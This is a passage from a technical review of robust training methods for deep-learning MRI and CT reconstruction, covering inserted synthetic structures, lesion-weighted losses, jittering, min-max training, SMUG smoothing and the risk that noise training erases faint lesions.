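The search for lost structures also yields training examples. Cheng and colleagues retrained networks on the structures those networks had lost, and Calivá and colleagues then tested whether this retraining also helps with real knee lesions.

### The training loop

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the average error over the training images. Robust training reduces the error for the hardest structure found in each image:

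$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta'\in S}\;\mathcal{L}\big(\theta,\;x+U(\delta'),\;y+\delta'\big)\Big]$$

As in the structure search, $y$ is the complete image, $x$ the zero-filled one and $U$ the function that deletes k-space samples. $S$ is the set of allowed structures, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training slices. In practice, the program repeats four steps:

1. Take a complete slice and its zero-filled version.
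2. Search for a structure that the current network reconstructs badly.
3. Add the structure to the target image and its undersampled version to the input.
4. Update the weights to reduce the loss.

The loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = L_{\text{image}} + 10\cdot\mathrm{NMSE}_T$$

$L_{\text{image}}$ is the network's usual whole-image loss, which is the mean absolute error for the U-Net and a loss based on SSIM for I-RIM. $\mathrm{NMSE}_T$ is the error within the structure and its 5-pixel border. The training set also included unaltered slices. Because the new loss includes $L_{\text{image}}$, training can start from a network already trained with it, which saves time.

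The loss favours the structure by much more than the factor of 10 suggests. Suppose a structure of 2 × 5 pixels has a brightness of 2 and its uniform surroundings have a brightness of 1. If the U-Net erases the structure, the mean absolute error over 102,400 pixels rises by about 0.0001. The error within the mask rises by 0.06, which is multiplied by 10 and so adds 0.6 to the loss, about 6,000 times as much as the error over all the pixels adds.

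#### Random search as data augmentation

Calivá and colleagues chose random search for the second step and note that this reduces the method to data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training images, such as rotated ones. The network affects the choice of shape only when the program draws several random shapes and keeps the one with the largest error. With a single draw per slice, there is no search, and the program just adds random shapes to the training images.

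Choosing the hardest of several shapes helps most early in training, when the network still fails to reconstruct many of them. Once the network has learned to reconstruct them, even the hardest of 11 is usually easy, and further progress requires more draws or a wider range of shapes. Each draw adds one reconstruction.

#### Choosing the final network

Training produces many versions of a network. Calivá and colleagues ignored the structure term when choosing among them and kept the version with the lowest ordinary reconstruction loss on the validation slices. This avoids choosing a version that has specialised in the synthetic shapes. It also favours versions with good overall image quality, which may partly explain why image quality barely changed. Calivá and colleagues reported their results on the same validation slices, so no separate test set confirms them.

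#### Larger structures

For I-RIM, the training structures had between 10 and 1,000 connected pixels. Calivá and colleagues wanted to use the same range for the U-Net, but its training did not converge, so they limited its structures to 10 pixels. They give no reason for the failure. The failure is somewhat surprising, because large, compact structures have more of their signal in the fully sampled centre of k-space than small ones do.

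Aliasing may have caused the failure. If all sizes are equally likely, the average structure has about 500 pixels, and the missing k-space lines spread strong ghosts of it across the image. The U-Net has to remove these ghosts without comparing its output with the measurements, whereas I-RIM refers back to the measurements as it refines the image. An unsuitable learning rate could also have been the cause. Starting with 10-pixel structures and slowly raising the size limit would show whether size is the obstacle.

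### Results on synthetic structures

Robust training greatly reduced the number of lost structures. The table shows the share of validation slices in which the network lost at least one of 11 random 10-pixel structures, and the average highest error per slice:

| Network | Slices with a hit, ordinary training | Slices with a hit, robust training | Error, ordinary training | Error, robust training |
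|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, 4× | 88.89% | 3.41% | 0.580 | 0.042 |
| U-Net, 8× | 92.96% | 13.38% | 0.793 | 0.078 |
| I-RIM, 4× | 10.62% | 0.014% | 0.195 | 0.007 |
| I-RIM, 8× | 91.00% | 2.86% | 0.331 | 0.025 |

The 0.014% for I-RIM corresponds to one slice out of 7,135. Whole-image quality stayed almost the same. The largest changes were 0.07 decibels in PSNR and 0.002 in SSIM.

These figures measure success on the task the networks were trained for. The U-Net was trained and tested on random 10-pixel shapes, although the test used different slices. I-RIM had a slightly harder test because most of its training structures were probably much larger than 10 pixels. Neither result shows how the networks handle structures with soft edges or low contrast.

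Calivá and colleagues also did not test whether the retrained networks add false structures. Noise can resemble the faint trace of a structure, and the stable PSNR does not rule out a few false spots. Anyone who uses this method should count the bright spots in reconstructions of unaltered slices before and after retraining, using several random noise patterns.

### Transfer to real knee lesions

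To test the networks on real lesions, Calivá and colleagues calculated the error within 157 boxes that a radiologist had drawn around lesions in the validation scans. They also trained a third version of each network. This version used the same loss, but the mask $T$ covered the radiologist's boxes in the training scans instead of a synthetic structure. It involved no search and no inserted shapes, only extra weight on errors near real lesions. The table shows the average NMSE within the boxes:

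| Network | Ordinary training | Trained on synthetic structures | Trained on marked lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, 4× | 0.0521 | 0.0528 | 0.0544 |
| I-RIM, 4× | 0.0465 | 0.0457 | 0.0423 |
| U-Net, 8× | 0.0923 | 0.0910 | 0.0885 |
| I-RIM, 8× | 0.0709 | 0.0711 | 0.0642 |

Training on synthetic structures changed the error on real lesions by less than 2% in all four cases, and raised it in two. The large gains on synthetic structures therefore did not carry over to real lesions, at least by this measure. At 8×, the U-Net improved more on smaller lesions, as expected after training on tiny shapes, but I-RIM showed no such pattern.

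Training on marked lesions worked better for I-RIM, reducing the error by about 9% at both acceleration factors. The improvement was statistically significant for most types of lesion, although some types had only five to seven examples. Calivá and colleagues had intended this version as an upper bound on what synthetic structures could achieve, but for the U-Net at 4× it did worse than both other versions. They suggest that imperfect training and a shortage of lesions may explain this.

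Even with a 9% improvement, just as many lesions may disappear. The boxes include healthy tissue around each lesion, so a network can lower the average error by reproducing that tissue more accurately. The average can also fall while the few lesions that matter most still have very large errors. Counting the lesions whose contrast falls below a visible level would be more informative.

A musculoskeletal radiologist reviewing the reconstructions saw only slight improvements. In their 2020 conference slides, Cheng and colleagues show a small cartilage lesion in the femur that the ordinary U-Net turned into a poorly defined bright area. They describe the lesion as "preserved but less clear" after robust training. Calivá and colleagues acknowledge that one radiologist's opinion isn't enough and that a formal study needs several readers.

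### The lesion classifier and the 4.8% figure

Calivá and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to detect lesions in small image patches. They took SqueezeNet, a compact network trained on everyday photographs, and retrained its final stage on patches from complete knee scans. They then applied it to patches from the reconstructions. About half of the patches contained a lesion.

The next table shows the results for patches of 32 × 32 pixels at 4×. Sensitivity is the share of lesion patches that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of normal patches that it does not flag. The area under the ROC curve does not depend on the classifier's threshold.

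| Source of the patches | Sensitivity | Specificity | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete scan | 86.12% | 65.90% | 0.862 |
| U-Net, ordinary | 89.74% | 62.93% | 0.862 |
| U-Net, synthetic structures | 90.23% | 63.51% | 0.864 |
| U-Net, marked lesions | 91.13% | 62.11% | 0.867 |
| I-RIM, ordinary | 94.50% | 52.31% | 0.857 |
| I-RIM, synthetic structures | 94.09% | 54.20% | 0.858 |
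| I-RIM, marked lesions | 91.38% | 55.77% | 0.849 |

The paper's abstract states that robust training can reduce the rate of false negative features (4.8%). This figure matches the relative drop in the share of lesion patches that the classifier missed with the U-Net, from 10.26% to 9.77%. The absolute drop is 0.49 percentage points, or about six patches out of more than 1,200.

Those six patches may not all come from different lesions, because the program cut out patches by moving a window two pixels at a time, and neighbouring patches can share 94% of their area. Calivá and colleagues also applied McNemar's test, which compares how many patches the classifier gets right only with the first network and how many it gets right only with the second. They found no significant difference between the ordinary and retrained U-Nets.

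The other settings do not strengthen the case for training on synthetic structures. With 64 × 64 patches at 8×, the U-Net's share of missed patches fell from 39.94% to 38.00%, again a relative drop of about 5%. For I-RIM, the training slightly increased the share of missed patches at both patch sizes and both acceleration factors.

#### Why the classifier is a weak measure

At 4× acceleration, the classifier found more of the lesions in 32 × 32 patches from every reconstruction than in patches from the complete scans. A reconstruction cannot contain more information about a lesion than the complete scan it was made from. The classifier was trained on complete scans, and the reconstructions probably differ from them in smoothness and texture, which seems to have made it more likely to call any patch abnormal. It flagged 48% of normal patches as abnormal in the I-RIM reconstructions, compared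 with 34% in the complete scans.

The area under the ROC curve avoids this problem, but it barely differs between the images. For the ordinary U-Net at 8× acceleration, it was 0.860, almost the same as for complete scans, even though several radiologists judged 8× reconstructions in the 2020 fastMRI challenge clinically unacceptable. The area is therefore unlikely to reveal a small improvement in lesion quality.

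The larger patches gave more plausible results for the U-Net. Training on marked lesions raised its sensitivity at 4× from 69.87% to 73.08%, compared with 78.43% for complete scans, while specificity fell only from 83.12% to 82.73%. This is some evidence that giving real lesions extra weight helps the U-Net, even though its average error within the boxes went up.

A fairer test would set the classifier's threshold separately for each reconstruction method, so that it flags the same share of normal patches for all of them. It would also count each lesion once, however many patches show it. Calivá and colleagues recognise that the altered appearance of reconstructed images affects the classifier, and suggest adapting the classifier to those images.

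### Why training on lesions did not protect synthetic structures

The networks trained on marked lesions lost synthetic structures about as often as the ordinary networks, or more often. At 4× acceleration, the U-Net's hit rate was 88.09%, and I-RIM's rose from 10.62% to 17.39%. At 8×, the U-Net's average highest error rose from 0.79 to 1.07. An error above 1 means a completely black region would have been closer to the target.

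Calivá and colleagues take this as a sign that the synthetic shapes may not represent real lesions. A network that learns to reproduce cartilage, menisci and bone marrow more accurately is not trained on sharp bright shapes in random places, and may learn to treat them as artefacts. The loss also puts less weight on each pixel in a large box, because it measures the error relative to the brightness of the whole box.

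Another difference is that a program can generate a new synthetic structure for every training step, whereas the network trains on the same marked lesions repeatedly. Calivá and colleagues suspect that the network slightly overfit the real lesions and think a smaller network may work better with so few examples.

Training the network to keep one kind of structure helped little with the other, so a good score on one is not evidence about the other. Like the structure search, these experiments used only single-coil data, and all the scans were of one joint.

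### Lesion-weighted training in 2026

Several methods from 2026 give lesions or their surroundings extra weight. Bekbolat, Askhatova and colleagues (2026), in *ROI-SSIM guided framework for 3D knee MRI reconstruction under artifact degradation*, used the fastMRI+ boxes for the anterior cruciate ligament, meniscus and cartilage. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = L_1 + L_{\text{SSIM}} + 2\sum_{r}\big(1-\mathrm{SSIM}_r\big)$$

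where $L_1$ and $L_{\text{SSIM}}$ cover the whole volume and $\mathrm{SSIM}_r$ is the similarity within the boxes for tissue $r$. They left out bone marrow oedema, cysts and several other findings. The network is a vision transformer, which splits the volume into small blocks and learns how they relate to one another.

Bekbolat and colleagues trained three versions on single-coil knee scans at 4×. With whole-image losses only, SSIM over the whole volume was 0.819. Adding a penalty on absolute errors within the boxes gave 0.820, and adding the similarity penalty instead gave 0.823. PSNR fell from 32.5 to 32.4 decibels. The extra penalties therefore did little harm to the rest of the image, but the difference in SSIM is too small to confirm without repeated training runs.

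They also report better structural similarity within the boxes. When they added simulated artefacts such as motion and ringing, similarity fell by 2.9% within the boxes and by 6.8% over the whole volume. The boxed tissue may simply be less affected by those artefacts, so crediting the loss function would require comparing both figures with those of a network trained without the extra weight. They also chose the final version of the network by its score within the boxes, on the same validation scans they used for the results.

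Marked boxes exist for only a few public datasets. Ju, He and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model-Guided Deep Unrolling Enables Personalized, Fast MRI*, let a second network predict where the abnormalities are. They adapted CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, using only 12 annotated cases per dataset. It produces a map $m$ of suspicious regions, and the loss for their unrolled network, PASS, includes the term

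$$\|m\odot(\hat{x}-x)\|^2$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction and $x$ the complete image. The map also guides a module that sharpens the suspicious regions, and it helps train a further network that chooses which k-space lines to collect for each patient.

On brain scans at 8× acceleration, PASS had a higher SSIM within lesion boxes than a competing method, PDAC (0.971 against 0.942), although their scores over the whole image were almost the same (0.968 and 0.969). It isn't clear how much of this improvement comes from the loss. In a separate comparison on another type of brain scan, choosing the k-space lines for each patient raised PSNR by more than 7 decibels over random sampling. On those scans, PASS led the other methods within lesion boxes by 5.9 to 16.9 decibels at 4×, so better sampling could explain much of its lead.

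PASS calculates the map from an intermediate reconstruction, so the map can't highlight a lesion that the reconstruction has completely erased. The network that chooses the k-space lines starts from a blurry image made from the central lines alone. Ju and colleagues acknowledge that this may limit its sensitivity to fine abnormalities.

A classifier trained on complete scans identified masses more accurately in PASS's 4× reconstructions (0.833) than in the complete scans themselves (0.761), the same odd result as with the knee classifier. Ju and colleagues interpret this as a diagnostic advantage of their method. Another possibility is that the sharpening module makes suspicious regions look more like typical lesions, which would help the classifier identify real masses but could also create false ones. Counting false alarms in healthy patients would help distinguish the two explanations.

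*End-to-end prostate lesion segmentation and detection from undersampled diffusion-weighted MRI* (2026) trains reconstruction and lesion outlining together in one network, VarNet-Seg. Errors in the outlines then change how the network combines and refines the raw data, which directly rewards reconstructions that keep lesions detectable. However, a radiologist may need to see different details from those that help a program outline a lesion, so the images still need their own evaluation.

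A network may not need lesion labels to preserve lesions better. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Auditing Residual Drifting for Pathology-Preserving Accelerated Knee MRI*, used the fastMRI+ boxes only to evaluate their network. Its loss penalizes errors at the k-space positions that the scan skipped, where much of the fine detail lies. They report that the network had the highest SSIM among eight methods at 4×, 8× and 12×, preserved structure in the lesion regions and made a classifier's meniscus findings more stable. Calivá and colleagues had proposed inserting realistic artificial lesions during training, but none of these four methods does so.

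### More varied training data

Calivá and colleagues suspected that networks lose small abnormalities partly because such features are rare in the training data. In *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI*, Lin and Heckel (2023) tested a closely related question by training U-Nets, vision transformers and E2E-VarNets on brain images without abnormalities, or on images both with and without them. They used the fastMRI+ labels to collect 4,500 images without abnormalities and 2,500 with them, and measured SSIM within the abnormal regions at 4× acceleration.

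The networks trained only on healthy brains reconstructed both small and large abnormalities about as well as those also trained on diseased brains. A network evidently does not need tumours in its training set to reconstruct them, provided that the training images vary enough in contrast and scanner type. The result also suggests that adding ordinary lesion images to a training set will achieve little unless the loss gives the lesions more weight.

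Lin and Heckel's result does not rule out that networks lose very small lesions. They called an abnormality small if it covered up to 1% of the image. In a 320 × 320 image, that limit is about 1,000 pixels, a hundred times the size of the synthetic structures.

Varied training data helped more when the test scans came from a different source. Lin and Heckel trained networks on 13 datasets with 413,000 slices in total, covering knees, brains, prostates and several makes of scanner. On four datasets they had never seen, these networks clearly outperformed networks trained only on fastMRI knees or brains, and they did equally well on fastMRI itself. They usually still did somewhat worse than networks trained on the new data.

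Training for too long undid some of this benefit. In one experiment, Lin and Heckel trained a U-Net on brain scans and tested it on knees. After 15 passes through the data, its performance on knees began to fall, while its performance on brains still improved slightly. They recommend stopping early, once gains on the kind of data used for training become marginal. Someone training a network on synthetic structures could similarly set aside lesions of a different type and stop when the network's results on them get worse.

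## Training a network to withstand measurement noise

Training against noise, unlike training on inserted structures, changes the measurements but not the target image. This makes the network less sensitive to noise, but can also make it less sensitive to a lesion that only slightly changes the measurements.

### Jittering

In jittering, which adds random noise $w$ to the measurements during training, the network's weights $\theta$ minimise

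$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f_\theta(y+w)-x\|^2, \qquad w \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_w^2 I)$$

An image with a single value shows the effect. Suppose $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and the scanner records $y = x + z$ with a noise variance of 0.04. Among methods that multiply $y$ by a fixed factor, the one with the smallest average squared error uses

$$\frac{1}{1+0.04} = 0.96$$

Training with added noise of variance 0.09 lowers the best factor to $1/(1+0.04+0.09) = 0.885$. A measurement error then changes the output by 0.885 times its size instead of 0.96 times, which makes the output 8% less sensitive to such errors. But the output shows only 88.5% of the true value, and the average squared error on ordinary measurements rises 16%, from 0.0385 to 0.0446.

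Features that the scan records weakly lose much more. If the scanner records $x$ at strength $s$ and the total noise variance in training is $v$, the best factor is $s/(s^2+v)$, and the output shows a share $s^2/(s^2+v)$ of the feature. The table compares $v = 0.04$ with $v = 0.13$:

| Strength $s$ | Share shown, no jittering | Share shown, jittering | Growth of errors, no jittering | Growth of errors, jittering |
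|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 88% | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 86% | 66% | 1.72 | 1.32 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 24% | 2.50 | 1.18 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 7% | 2.00 | 0.71 |

For a feature recorded at a fifth of its strength, jittering reduces both the growth of errors and the share of the feature that survives by more than half. A neural network can do better than a fixed factor if other parts of the image help identify the feature.

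### When jittering matches worst-case training

Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023), in *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering*, asked when jittering also minimises the average worst-case error

$$R_\varepsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|e\|\le\varepsilon}\|f(y+e)-x\|^2\Big]$$

They proved that it does for linear denoising, where the measurements are the image plus noise and every image is a mixture of a fixed set of patterns. The proof assumes a large number of patterns, in which case the best method keeps only the part of the measurements that these patterns can produce and shrinks it by one common factor. Jittering leads to the same method when its noise level is set by the theorem's formula.

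The single-value example carries over to this setting. If the average squared norm is 1 for the image, 0.04 for the measurement noise within the set of patterns and 0.09 for the added noise within that set, ordinary training gives a factor of 0.962 and training with the added noise gives 0.885. The lower factor is the best defence against perturbations of up to 38% of the image's norm, and it reduces the worst-case squared error from 0.312 to 0.297. Against perturbations of up to 2%, the best factor is 0.958, almost the same as in ordinary training. This is consistent with the experiments of Krainovic and colleagues, in which ordinary denoising networks were already fairly robust.

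CT and MRI scanners record some patterns much more strongly than others, and the equivalence then breaks down. For a small amount of added noise, the jittering objective is approximately

$$\|f(y)-x\|^2 + \sigma_w^2\,\|J\|_F^2$$

where the matrix $J$ describes how each pixel responds to each measurement. The term $\|J\|_F^2$ adds up the squares of all the factors by which the network magnifies changes in independent directions. A worst-case perturbation mainly exploits the largest factor. Jittering therefore also suppresses directions that pose little danger, and detail is lost there for no benefit. Krainovic and colleagues give a formula for the best worst-case linear method with a general scanner. Simulations support it, but they have not proved it. The gap between this method and jittering was typically small.

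They also trained U-Nets to denoise photographs, sharpen blurred ones and reconstruct single-coil fastMRI knee scans at 4× acceleration. For denoising, jittering made the networks as robust as worst-case training did. For MRI and deblurring, it improved on ordinary training but did not match worst-case training. At high noise levels, jittering produced smoother images, especially in deblurring. Directly adding the penalty on $J$ gave less smooth images but took more computation.

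A training run with jittering takes no longer than an ordinary one. On colour photographs, each took 3.0 hours on one graphics processor, while worst-case training with three search steps took 9.7 hours. However, Krainovic and colleagues chose the noise level by training networks at many levels and comparing them. Four such runs would take 12 hours, longer than one run of worst-case training.

They infer that the slight noise usually present in real training data already makes networks somewhat more robust. This works only if the target image doesn't contain the same noise, but in fastMRI it does.

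### Min-max training

Min-max training uses the most harmful perturbation that a program can find in place of random noise. Raj and colleagues combine it with ordinary training:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\|f_\theta(y)-x\|^2+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|f_\theta(y+\delta)-x\|^2\Big]$$

As in training on inserted structures, the program alternates between searching for the worst perturbation, here usually by projected gradient ascent, and updating the weights. Each search step requires another forward and backward pass through the network, which is why training took three times as much computation in the photograph experiment. The method does not guarantee that a neural network will be robust, because the search may miss the worst perturbation.

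#### A second network that generates the perturbations

Raj and colleagues replaced the search with a generator, a second network $G$ that takes the measurements and returns a perturbation. $G$ is trained to increase the reconstruction error, while $f$ is trained to reduce it. A penalty discourages perturbations larger than the size limit. Training starts with only unperturbed scans, because perturbations computed for an untrained $f$ are essentially random and made the training diverge. After that, each iteration splits a batch of 128 examples into four parts, updates $G$ on each part, and then updates $f$ on the whole batch.

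One pass through $G$ is much faster than a search, but the perturbations may be weaker. Saberi, Zhang and Akçakaya (2025) note in *Training-Free Adversarial Robustness in Computational MRI* that network-generated attacks often do less damage than gradient searches. Raj and colleagues evaluated their networks with gradient ascent instead of $G$, which avoided an overly easy test.

The reasons for testing networks with perturbed measurements instead of perturbed images also apply to training. For the four-pixel scanner, the exact inverse amplifies some measurement errors 100-fold, and training only on image perturbations would never expose this.

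#### What the linear analysis shows

Raj and colleagues derived the best linear method for noise-free measurements of images whose values are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Their formula applies to a simpler version of min-max training, in which all images share one perturbation. They consider this version too weak for training a robust network, but it clearly shows what the worst-case term does.

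The exact inverse magnifies a pattern of strength $s$ by $1/s$. Min-max training lowers every factor above a limit $q$ to $q$ and leaves the others alone. If the limit affects the $m$ weakest patterns, with strengths $s_1$ to $s_m$, then

$$q = \frac{s_1+\dots+s_m}{s_1^2+\dots+s_m^2+\lambda\varepsilon^2/(1+\lambda)}$$

Take a scanner that records three patterns at strengths 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The exact inverse has factors of 1, 10 and 100. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the limit is 7.3. The next table compares this method with jittering at the noise level that gives the same largest factor:

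| Strength of the pattern | Share shown, min-max | Share shown, jittering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.6% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 73% |
| 0.01 | 7.3% | 2.6% |

For the same worst-case growth, min-max training keeps nearly three times as much of the weakest pattern, but still loses almost all of it.

In a simulation with 20 unknown values and 10 measurements, a trained linear network came within about 2.4% of the predicted solution. Raj and colleagues then tested neural networks on images of digits and faces, using two kinds of random measurement matrix. When the matrix's largest singular value was about twice its smallest, min-max training reduced the error by a similar amount at all perturbation sizes, including zero. When the ratio was eight or nine, min-max training made little difference on unperturbed data, but its advantage grew with the size of the perturbation.

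Their CT experiment used clinical images and a network that cleans up FBP images from 143 views spread over 180°. After an attack, the ordinary network's images contained streaks that were mostly absent with min-max training. They compared the CT images only by eye, so the size of the benefit is unknown, and they did not test whether the reconstructions preserved lesions.

### Smoothing inside an unrolled network

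Randomised smoothing comes from research on image classifiers. It feeds several noisy copies of the input to a network and averages the outputs:

$$g(y) = \mathbb{E}_\eta\,[f(y+\eta)]$$

Unlike jittering, this also adds noise each time the network reconstructs a scan. *SMUG* (2023) reports that smoothing an entire MRI network in this way is ineffective, and proposes smoothing only the learned image correction inside each step of an unrolled network. The name stands for "smoothed unrolling". If $D$ is the network that makes the correction, each step computes

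$$x^{n+1} = \arg\min_x\;\|Ax-y\|^2+\lambda\,\big\|x-\mathbb{E}_\eta[D(x^n+\eta)]\big\|^2$$

The program adds noise to copies of the current image, not to the measurements, and averages the corrected copies before comparing the result with the data. In training, $D$ first learns to remove noise from complete images. The whole unrolled network then learns to reconstruct scans, with a second loss that keeps $D(x^n+\eta)$ close to $D(t)$, where $t$ is the reference image.

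The journal version, *Robust MRI Reconstruction by Smoothed Unrolling (SMUG)*, adds a weighted form. Plain averaging can blur structure, so a small extra network gives each corrected copy a weight, and better copies generally receive higher weights. The table shows the PSNR in decibels when the researchers applied these methods to E2E-VarNet and tested 64 images:

| Method | Clean data | Random noise | Worst-case noise |
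|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary E2E-VarNet | 32.83 | 30.15 | 23.78 |
| Smoothing the whole network | 32.58 | 30.67 | 24.56 |
| SMUG | 32.64 | 31.24 | 27.85 |
| Weighted SMUG | 32.78 | 31.43 | 28.26 |

SMUG gained about 4 decibels against worst-case noise and lost only 0.2 decibels on clean data, though its score under worst-case noise was still almost 5 decibels below its clean score. Smoothing the whole network gained less than 1 decibel.

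The researchers also applied SMUG to MoDL, an unrolled network with eight steps. The SMUG version stayed stable when they varied the number of steps between 1 and 16, but the ordinary network did not. They trained at 4× acceleration and tested from 2× to 8×. At 2×, min-max training and a diffusion model scored higher than SMUG. SMUG took about 25 seconds per scan, and image quality stopped improving after 10 to 12 noisy copies.

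Choosing the amount of smoothing noise involves the same compromise as in jittering. As the noise increased, a perturbation changed the output less and less, but the error against the reference image first fell and then rose, because too much noise removes detail.

#### Conflicting comparisons with min-max training

In the SMUG experiments on brain scans, min-max training was about as robust as SMUG against worst-case noise but lost more quality on clean data. It also took much longer to train, with a 30-step search for each example. Saberi and colleagues ranked the methods differently using their own MoDL networks at 4× acceleration. Under attack, min-max training reached 34.0 decibels on both knee and brain scans, while SMUG reached 28.2 on knee scans and 29.7 on brain scans. SMUG also took longer to train, about 1,548 minutes compared with 1,200 for min-max training.

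The two studies don't settle which form of training is better, because their attacks and scans differed and each group was promoting its own method. Saberi and colleagues, whose method is a correction that needs no retraining, perturbed the zero-filled image and skipped k-space lines at regular intervals. The SMUG researchers perturbed k-space and skipped lines at random. Saberi and colleagues found that images from min-max training were blurred and those from SMUG still had artefacts. Both methods did worse when the perturbation was twice as strong as in training.

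#### What the SMUG theorem guarantees

The SMUG researchers prove that a perturbation $\delta$ changes the output after $n$ steps by at most $C_n\|\delta\|$. The proof requires only that the output of $D$ has a limited norm. However, $C_n$ grows with every step unless the smoothing noise has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma > \frac{M\alpha}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

where $M$ is twice the largest norm that $D$ can produce and $\alpha$ is the norm of $(A^*A+I)^{-1}$, which equals 1 for an undersampled single-coil scan.

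This condition is far too strict for practical use. $D$ must be able to produce the patient's image, so $M$ is at least $2\|x\|$ and $\sigma$ must exceed about $0.8\|x\|$ in every pixel. Over 320 × 320 pixels, the norm of the noise would be about 250 times that of the image, and no denoiser could recover anything from the noisy image. At usable noise levels, the bound is too large to be informative, so the evidence for SMUG's robustness is experimental.

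### Networks with provable stability

*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) proves that, for many simple classification problems, accurate and stable networks exist but standard training on a fixed architecture does not find them. Although the result concerns classification rather than reconstruction, it gives a reason to construct a stable network directly instead of relying on training to find one.

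Colbrook, Antun and Hansen took this approach with FIRENETs (fast iterative restarted networks). Each layer performs part of an optimisation algorithm, using weights calculated from the scanner model rather than learned from example images. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020) reports that such a network can be accurate and stable under certain conditions, such as sparsity in levels. An image is sparse in levels if only a few wavelet components matter at each scale, with a separate limit on their number for each scale.

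Guarantees for sparse reconstruction usually have the form

$$\|f(Ax+e)-x\| \le C_1\|e\| + C_2\,\rho(x)$$

where $\rho(x)$ measures how far the image is from meeting the sparsity condition. Suppose that a healthy slice $x$ and a diseased slice $x'$ both meet it, so that $\rho$ is zero for both. Treating the measurements of $x$ as noisy measurements of $x'$ gives

$$\|x-x'\| \le C_1\,\|A(x-x')\|$$

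With $C_1 = 10$, if two such slices differ only by a lesion, that lesion must therefore leave at least a tenth of its norm in the measurements. The patch of 10 mm stripes in the 120° CT example leaves only about 0.3% of its norm, so a guarantee that covered slices with and without the patch would need a $C_1$ of more than 300. A stability proof relies on a set of images and a sampling pattern for which the conflict between accuracy and stability is mild, so it does not remove that conflict.

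Anyone relying on such a guarantee has to check that the sampling pattern suits the kind of sparsity and that images of real patients, including those with lesions, come close to meeting the condition. If fine texture makes $\rho(x)$ large, the bound permits a large error even without noise.

### Training against changes in the sampling pattern

A scanner may also sample k-space at slightly different positions from those the network expects. *On The Role of K-Space Acquisition in MRI Reconstruction Domain-Generalization*, published in December 2025, tests training against worst-case changes of this kind. The researchers trained a U-Net and a vision transformer on fastMRI brain scans at 4× acceleration. For about half the examples, they changed the sampling pattern in the direction that most increased the error. The changes grew stronger over the first four passes through the data and then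 gradually faded.

They did not test whether the networks could withstand such changes after training. Instead, they tested the networks on M4Raw, a set of brain scans from a low-field scanner. The table shows the average change in PSNR compared with ordinary training, for networks with a fixed sampling pattern:

| Network and sampling | Worst-case pattern changes | Random pattern changes | Noise added to the image |
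|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, parallel lines | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.36 |
| U-Net, parallel lines | +0.10 | −0.46 | −1.50 |
| Transformer, radial lines | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.13 |
| U-Net, radial lines | +0.41 | +0.57 | +0.58 |

Two of the eight gains from pattern changes are negative and several are tiny, although the paper's conclusion describes the gains as consistent. Worst-case changes helped most with parallel lines. With radial lines, random changes worked at least as well and need no gradient calculation. On the original fastMRI data, worst-case training changed PSNR by between −0.3 and +0.02 decibels.

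Learning the k-space positions during training made a much larger difference. For the U-Net with radial lines, it improved PSNR on M4Raw by 4.4 decibels. The study is therefore better evidence for learning the sampling pattern than for training against worst-case changes to it.

The results for image noise also show that jittering doesn't necessarily help with a new scanner. It made the U-Net 1.5 decibels worse with parallel lines.

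### How noise training can erase faint lesions

Let $d$ be a lesion and $Ad$ its contribution to the measurements. If $\|Ad\|$ is smaller than the limit $\varepsilon$ used in min-max training, the search for worst-case noise may add $Ad$ to the measurements of a healthy slice while the training target remains the healthy image. The network then learns to leave the lesion out when it receives exactly the data that a patient with the lesion would produce.

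The problem starts at half that limit. If $\|Ad\|$ is at most $2\varepsilon$, perturbing the measurements of both the healthy and the diseased slice can make them identical, so no network can reconstruct both correctly. Someone training a network should therefore choose the faintest lesion it must reconstruct, calculate $\|Ad\|$ for that lesion and keep $\varepsilon$ below half of it.

This limit is very low for a small lesion. A lesion of 10 pixels with a contrast equal to the root-mean-square brightness of a 320 × 320 image has about 1% of the image's norm. If the lesion is sharp and three pixels wide, the part of it that a single-coil 4× scan records has about 0.6% of the image's norm. A safe $\varepsilon$ would be below roughly 0.3% of the measurements' norm. Krainovic and colleagues illustrate their MRI results with perturbations of about 5.5%. If the scan records nearly all of the image's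 norm, a perturbation of that size can cancel a lesion of the same contrast covering 300 pixels, or nearly 9 × 9 mm.

Setting $\varepsilon$ equal to the norm of the scanner's ordinary noise is usually much too strict. With 25,600 samples, random noise of 2% typically has a component of only about 0.01% along the lesion's trace. The lesion would remain easy to detect under such noise, but a worst-case perturbation of 2% could cancel it. Jittering at the scanner's actual noise level is therefore much less likely to make the network remove this lesion than min-max training with a limit of the same norm. Jittering at a higher level can still make the network remove fainter lesions. Even when Huang and colleagues retrained their CT network on realistic Poisson noise, the network smoothed the lesion.

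The main results for jittering, the perturbation generator and SMUG are errors or quality scores for whole images, which do not measure performance on small lesions. The structure search with random 10-pixel shapes could measure this. Someone building a network would run the search on the same network before and after noise training, using structures of decreasing contrast.

| Threat | Method | Extra training cost | Effect on clean images | Risk to faint lesions |
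|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random measurement noise | Jittering | None per run, but choosing the noise level takes several runs | Smoother at high noise levels | Low at the scanner's own noise level, higher above it |
| Worst-case measurement noise | Min-max training with a gradient search | About three times as long with three search steps | Blurring | High if $\varepsilon$ exceeds half the lesion's trace |
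| Worst-case noise, when a search is too slow | Min-max training with a generator | A second network to train | No loss on digits and faces | Same limit on $\varepsilon$; not tested on lesions |
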